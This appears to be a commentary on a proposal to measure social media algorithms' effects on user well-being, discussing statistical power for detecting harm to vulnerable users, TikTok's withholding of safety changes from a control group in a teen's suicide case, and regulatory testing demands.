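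Their criticism of outside studies is now partly out of date, since later field experiments have randomized real feeds. But those experiments measured average effects on a few thousand people, and an average can hide harm to the vulnerable people the Commission is worried about. Suppose a ranking worsens well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in a hundred and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.003 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 3.5 million people to detect it reliably. Only a platform can run a test that large. If researchers knew in advance who the vulnerable users were, about 350 of them would be enough, but finding them would probably also require the platform's data.

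Knott and colleagues rightly stress that their exercise would not affect users, because it only adds measurements to tests that companies run anyway. The tests themselves, however, may be harmful. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death cannot show whether the changes helped, but comparing that group's well-being with that of the other 90 percent could have. A regulator that asked for such comparisons would also have to decide when a company must end the test and give everyone the safer feed.

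The proposal also depends on a company agreeing to take part. The Commission's demand that TikTok test its algorithm regularly could remove that dependence if it became binding and specified what to measure. Like the field experiments, such tests would still miss effects that reach everyone through friends and creators.
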